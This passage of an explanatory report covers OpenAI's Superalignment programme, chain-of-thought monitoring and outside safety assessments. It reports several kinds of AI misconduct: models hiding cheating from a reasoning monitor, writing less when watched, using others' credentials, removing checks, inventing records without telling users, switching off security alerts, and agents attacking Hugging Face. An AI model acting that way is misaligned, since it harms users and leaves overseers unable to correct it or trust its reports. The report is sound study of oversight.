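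Pachocki worries most that aligned ideas may not survive further training on very hard goals. A model can learn to bend them until they justify whatever achieves the goal. He suspects this happened in recent cyber incidents involving another company's model. Weak-to-strong training has the same weakness, and production systems are now heavily optimized.

### Reading the chain of thought

According to Pachocki, chain-of-thought monitoring has been OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training worked. A monitor, usually another AI model, reads a model's written reasoning for signs that the model intends to misbehave. Training rewards the outcome and not the reasoning, so it gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. The monitor can't catch misbehaviour that doesn't involve written reasoning.

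Pachocki traces the idea to the development of reasoning models. In mid-2023, as OpenAI was forming the Superalignment team, a separate project called RLSlow produced the first results that convinced him this type of training would scale. When OpenAI released o1-preview, it hid the model's full reasoning from users, mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look acceptable, but also to stop others from training their own models on it.

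In March 2025, Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported that GPT-4o could read a stronger reasoning model's chain of thought and catch it cheating on programming tasks. Baker and Gao had both been primary authors on the superalignment team's weak-to-strong paper. The new study also had a weaker model oversee a stronger one, but the weaker model read the stronger one's reasoning instead of supplying labels for its training. When the researchers penalised the stronger model too heavily for thoughts about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing down its intention. That finding is the main reason for not basing a model's reward on its reasoning.

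The strongest case for a wider influence on production is that the same researchers took up a related question in their work on a method that OpenAI came to depend on. But the reasoning models that made the method possible came from another project, and none of the team's four papers tested the method.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), including Pachocki and Baker, recommended investing in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods, but warned that it was imperfect and possibly fragile. They asked developers to consider how development choices would affect whether people could still learn from a model's reasoning.

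In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of whether models can change their reasoning on instruction, such as by solving a genetics problem without writing "chromosome". The results looked reassuring, since a model that can do this might also be able to hide its intentions from a monitor. According to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, most of the more than 13 models in the study succeeded less than 10% of the time, though they were far better at controlling their final answers. GPT-5.4 Thinking controlled its reasoning in only 0.3% of cases when that reasoning was 10,000 characters long.

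*AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, a Financial Express article on GPT-6 Astra's system card, describes the model as much better than its predecessor at controlling its reasoning. In some tests, Astra also wrote less when told that someone was monitoring it. The tests were often deliberately adversarial and don't show that Astra routinely deceives users. Astra did better than its predecessor on several broader measures of alignment, but its greater control over its reasoning makes it harder for OpenAI to check whether that improvement is genuine.

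Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models have become better at thinking about and manipulating their own reasoning. Better pretraining also lets them solve more problems without writing out any reasoning.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) supports the last two explanations. The researchers measured how well models perform without written reasoning and how well they control their reasoning when they write it out. Models that predicted text better in pretraining or had certain changes to their architecture could do more without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase control over the reasoning. The March study had found that one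 kind of reinforcement learning greatly reduced that control, so the effect probably depends on how developers train the model. The researchers call both measurements imperfect proxies, but expect monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

Developers may be able to slow or partly reverse this. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI proposed guidelines in September 2026 under which automated graders would not see a model's reasoning. That helps preserve the original logic, but it does not address a model that needs no written reasoning.

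Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. It uses no monitor, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. They tested it on three models whose reasoning other training had made less useful for monitoring, and monitoring improved in all three. It is less clear whether this would hold in a model actively trying to mislead its developers, because reasoning can predict an answer well and still leave out the motive for it.

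### Other checks before release

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes fixed tests for known failures, monitoring of models in training and real use, and auditor agents that search for new failures. An auditor changes a task or its environment, observes how the model responds, and adjusts its next attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and inventing replacement records without telling the user.

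The auditors closely resemble the automated search for problematic behaviour in the 2023 plan, and OpenAI uses the failures they find to test its other safeguards. But the team published almost nothing on how to build such a search, so OpenAI is continuing the plan more than using the team's results. Interpretability, the team's main validation work, is not one of the three approaches.

Each of these checks has limits. Models can recognise a test and behave differently, sometimes unexpectedly. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Monitoring can miss rare failures, and a test that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI therefore combines alignment tests with sandboxes that contain models during research and close monitoring once staff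 start using them, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

### Did the methods help to align GPT-5?

Leike wanted the team's methods to help align a model such as GPT-5. The system card for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, describes a training method called safe completions, which rewards the most helpful answer within safety rules instead of teaching the model simply to comply or refuse. OpenAI also monitored the model's written reasoning for deception. Neither method comes from the team's four papers.

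Critique models are the most plausible exception. OpenAI had begun using them in data labelling more than a year before GPT-5, so they may well have improved some of its training data. No public evidence shows how much of the data they affected or whether they made the model better aligned. Based on what OpenAI has disclosed, critique models have not been shown to meet Leike's test, and weak-to-strong training, prover-verifier games and sparse autoencoders appear not to have met it.

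The record is no clearer for GPT-5's successors. Pachocki says GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because of advances OpenAI had long been working on, but he doesn't name them. Some could have come from the Superalignment team's research. His two examples of concrete progress in alignment and monitoring are RLHF and chain-of-thought monitoring, and he says both were closely tied to general progress in AI. Leike helped develop RLHF in 2017, six years before the team began.

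## How critics and defenders judge the programme as a whole

The Superalignment team worked for about ten of its planned 48 months, so its papers should not be judged as the product of a four-year effort. The goal also belonged to OpenAI as much as to the team. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute. The team may therefore have done well with the time and resources it had, even if OpenAI misses the goal.

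### The promised computing power

OpenAI dedicated "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Research on large models needs many graphics processors (GPUs), and an AI company's research and product teams compete for a limited supply. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

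Less than a year later, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that its compute never came close to the promised 20%. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team's compute came from the company's regular budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. The sources said that senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra GPUs between budget rounds.

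One source said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%, and gave examples of ways to read the pledge. Every percentage in the table is a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

| Reading of the pledge | Each of the first three years | Fourth year |
|---|---|---|
| The full 20% every year | 20% | 20% |
| 20% in total, spread evenly | 5% | 5% |
| 20% in total, mostly at the end | 1% or 2% | 17% or 14% |

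On the last reading, OpenAI could have given almost no compute to a team that lasted ten months and still claimed to be on schedule. It could also argue that it had promised the compute for work on the problem, not for one team. Neither argument would be much of an excuse, since OpenAI had used the pledge to show how seriously it took the problem. The pledge should also have become easier to keep over time, because it covered only compute secured by July 2023, which would be a shrinking share of the total as OpenAI acquired more. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's requests for comment.

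Kahn's sources stayed anonymous for fear of losing their jobs or equity, and outsiders cannot check the figures. But the sources all agreed that the team had received far less than 20%. Leike also said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports their account of a shortage but does not show how large it was.

The shortage of GPUs is a better explanation for how little the team published than for how far its results were from a solution. According to one source, the shortage kept the team from pursuing its more ambitious ideas, and that may well be true of some experiments. McAleese and colleagues, for example, never found out which balance of real and invented bugs would give the best training data, because each setting needed its own round of RLHF. But more GPUs would not obviously have helped the team explain why weak supervision worked so badly for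 reward models, and they would not have removed the reconstruction error that Gao and colleagues expected to remain however many features they used.

### How the team ended

In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, with Sutskever voting in favour. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever said he deeply regretted his part in the firing, left the board and never went back to work at OpenAI, although he did not formally leave until May 2024. Kahn's sources contradicted reports that Sutskever had continued to lead the team remotely.

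The team therefore had both of its leaders for less than five months. According to the sources, Sutskever was its only member with enough influence in the company to win arguments about compute. Five of the sources said access to compute got worse after the board dispute, while another said it had been a problem from the start.

Leike resigned in May 2024, a few days after OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team's research had become harder and harder to do. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

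Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike and wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They wanted rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". Kahn interpreted this as a shift from theoretical work on future models to testing models already in development.

All four of the team's papers report experiments on real models, so "theoretical" is a poor description of its output. But critics and defenders did disagree about how much to spend on problems that current models don't yet have, and later events give each side some support. Chain-of-thought monitoring, OpenAI's main way of checking alignment, grew out of its work on reasoning models, not the Superalignment programme. That method is becoming less reliable as models improve, which is the sort of problem OpenAI created the team to work on in advance.

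### A starting point for other researchers

Burns argued for the team's approach in his preview talk, a few days before its first paper came out. He presented the confidence loss as proof that simple methods could make a large difference, though he did not think it was the main contribution. He presented the experiment itself as a way for many people to make steady progress. He thought the field needed more researchers doing ordinary machine-learning work, and said alignment felt "more like a normal ML problem than probably ever before".

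He also acknowledged the limits, calling the results "signs of life" and saying that researchers were still "extremely ignorant" about when and why the methods work. He thought people would have to understand a method before they could trust it with a superhuman model, even if it scored well.

In the talk, Burns announced that OpenAI would offer $7 million in grants and more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the paper. OpenAI later dropped the prizes and put that money into the grants, which partly funded a theoretical analysis of weak-to-strong generalization in 2024.

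An audience member asked how anyone could tell whether a model had generalized as people intended if nobody had the correct answers. Burns strongly suspected that researchers could estimate this without labels. For instance, they might check whether several different generalizations all fit the constraints they had placed on the model. If those generalizations led to very different predictions, people should not trust the model.

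In 2023, Burns could only guess whether a method could work without labels. Li and Cai have since partly answered that question with a worst-case proof that no such method always works. This counts against the plan, although Burns's suggestion might still help in less extreme cases.

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives qualified support to scalable oversight, the team's other approach to training. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he says that basic methods have worked better than he expected, but that people have put less effort into developing them than he had hoped. His view supports the team's decision to work on scalable oversight, though he was not assessing its papers.

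Greenblatt also had to rely on AI help when he and two other outside researchers investigated how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three had six days on site and far too much material to read. They handed much of the analysis to AI agents and acknowledged that the agents' judgement was significantly worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often incomplete, wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand.

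This was an unplanned test of scalable oversight on real work. AI help let the three investigators cover more material than they could have read themselves, but they also had to catch its errors, much as CriticGPT's users did when it reported bugs that didn't exist. Those users could check a complaint against a short program, while the investigators were trying to work out what a large group of agents had done and why, which is closer to the work that people would have to oversee under the Superalignment plan.

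### Doubts about the strategy

A different objection is to the strategy of using weaker AI systems to align smarter ones, regardless of the quality of the individual papers. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that this approach should make some easy gains and succeed in many possible futures, but that it should not be the only plan. The approach depends on AI progress being slow and coordinated enough for people to solve problems as they arise.

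The essay argues that the result is likely to be ambiguous rather than an obvious failure. Developers would not know whether their alignment methods had worked, and would have to choose between taking a risk on a superhuman system and holding it back. Leike had worried about much the same situation in 2023.

OpenAI's position in late 2026 resembles that description, because Pachocki reports progress on alignment while the company's main method of confirming it gets weaker.

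Some researchers are much more hopeful, and if they are right, much of the programme was unnecessary. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he left his job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming alignment research makes no further progress.

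Garriga-Alonso's two main reasons are his beliefs that models now learn human values fairly well from pretraining, and that developers can tolerate many failures because each new model is only somewhat more capable than the last. Dalrymple considers current models more aligned than he had expected and is optimistic about using weaker AI systems to monitor stronger ones.

Leike accepted a version of the first point in 2023, but thought the hard part was getting a model to act on what it understands. He agrees that developers can improve their safeguards one model at a time, but told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, also thinks the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people. Greenblatt expects many current methods to start failing once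 models are far beyond human ability.

Critics and defenders disagree largely about whether developers will continue to notice failures in time to learn from them. The attack on Hugging Face supports both views, because the damage was limited and OpenAI changed its safeguards afterwards, but no one contained the attack until it had already happened. The attack is weaker evidence about superhuman systems, which might hide their failures better.

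Even the hopeful estimates do not imply that superintelligence alignment is solved. A 5% chance of extinction leaves much less confidence than Leike wanted before anyone relied on a solution. Greenblatt thinks the risk from misalignment depends so strongly on how hard people try that political will, international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring it down to 7%. If he is right, OpenAI's failure to provide the promised compute could have affected the risk itself, as well as one team's reputation.

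### OpenAI's own assessment

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. His judgement includes OpenAI. It concerns the next few steps beyond current models, which is a less demanding standard than the 2023 goal of aligning a superintelligence, so if he is right, OpenAI has not met that goal either.

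The team studied how models generalize. Pachocki says researchers have no satisfactory theory of this and probably won't have one soon without help from more powerful AI. He therefore thinks OpenAI's ability to check its alignment methods matters even more than the methods themselves.

In December OpenAI added that evidence justifying confidence in one generation of models may not be enough for the next. Its examples include an agent that misunderstood a user's instruction not to send Slack messages and switched off security alerts as a result. This complicates a plan in which each aligned system helps align its successor, because people would have to establish trust again with each new system, and each would be harder to test.

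Pachocki returned to the subject in November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that AI companies agree on limits to development, based partly on how well their models predict text. The measure he uses is the logarithm of perplexity:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(next token)

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Lower values mean better predictions. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. If the logarithm is natural, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 40% to about 47%. The newer model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, even though this change seems small.

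Pachocki expects more such abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be. He also expects the main methods of auditing alignment to get worse by then, and models to become better at recognising tests. He proposes that developers not cross an agreed limit until they reach a specific monitoring milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring.

He raises several problems with the measure himself. Companies use different test texts, nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach, and written reasoning makes models much more capable without changing their perplexity. Perplexity also doesn't measure alignment. Developers could use it to decide when to stop and check their models, but alignment research would still have to supply the checks.

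His forecast is a further problem for the plan to automate that research. He thinks AI could bring a sudden run of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, and that alignment and monitoring probably won't progress fast enough for developers to make full use of those advances. Leike had hoped automation would benefit alignment more than pretraining.

Altman, Brockman and OpenAI published a wider version of the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026. They call for limits on how capable a superintelligence becomes relative to people. The Free Press Journal reports their argument that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. They also want developers to have to show that their safeguards are good enough before passing each new capability threshold.

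On the same day, Altman wrote that monitorability and alignment would limit progress in the near term, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. OpenAI said it had taken on a "real competitive cost" in September, when it stopped training and testing its most capable models to work on safety and security. It also said it would rather never build a superintelligence than give up human control over the future.

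In 2023 OpenAI set out to find technical methods for aligning a system much smarter than people. By its 2026 standard, having those methods would no longer be enough to justify building such a system without limits.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on OpenAI's essay, the educational technology writer Downes (2026) called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". OpenAI describes the limits as evolving, and Pachocki had asked the industry to set a first one without suggesting where it should be. The September pause shows that the company will sometimes hold back even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage. But a limit that developers can raise whenever they feel more confident restrains them only if someone else judges whether that confidence is justified.

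A September 2026 copy of OpenAI's announcement still includes the original goal of solving the problem within four years. Leike had told Filan that the team would tell the public if it failed, but he and Sutskever have left and the team no longer exists, so it is now up to OpenAI to report on the goal.

Pachocki's two essays don't mention the deadline or give a date for solving alignment. His first priority is to build an automated AI researcher, work with it on alignment and find ways for people to remain involved as AI improves itself. Seven months before the deadline, he was still asking for a reliable replacement for one method of monitoring.

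### Could OpenAI convince outsiders?

According to the announcement's footnote, a solution would also need evidence that convinces the machine-learning and safety community. The disagreement between Leike, Greenblatt and the more hopeful researchers is one sign that OpenAI has not met this condition, and how little outsiders can check for themselves is another.

Altman promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees have. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four organisations that will examine its models and safeguards.

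| Assessor | What it will examine | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control measures, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that its own tests may have missed | One training run at first; a separate test of OpenAI's monitors may follow |
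| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

These questions are close to the validation part of the 2023 plan, and Leike had said that the Superalignment team could not audit OpenAI's models because it was not independent. Critics also doubt that the assessors are independent enough. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that their access is very narrow, since only two of them seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*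 (2026) contrasts the programme with Altman's promise.

Mother Jones objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the research teams and choose which employees the teams speak to. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's assessment would be less extensive than the one METR had proposed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners without being forced to, but concludes that the programme falls short of what Altman promised.

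Apollo's terms are better than the general criticism suggests. It will publish two reports that include the questions it could not answer. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said and Apollo cannot verify it independently, Apollo cannot publish it, but it can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

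*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research's joint work with OpenAI, reports the uncomfortable result that as reinforcement learning continues, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what users ask for or what OpenAI's leaders say they want. Leike and his colleagues had warned in 2022 about a similar problem, models pleasing their human evaluators.

In the new assessment, Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Even if Apollo confirmed all four, its evidence would be about current models and the tests available for them. Convincing the community that a superintelligence would be aligned also requires an argument that the results would hold for a model much smarter than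 its assessors. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they end in March 2027, about four months before OpenAI's deadline.
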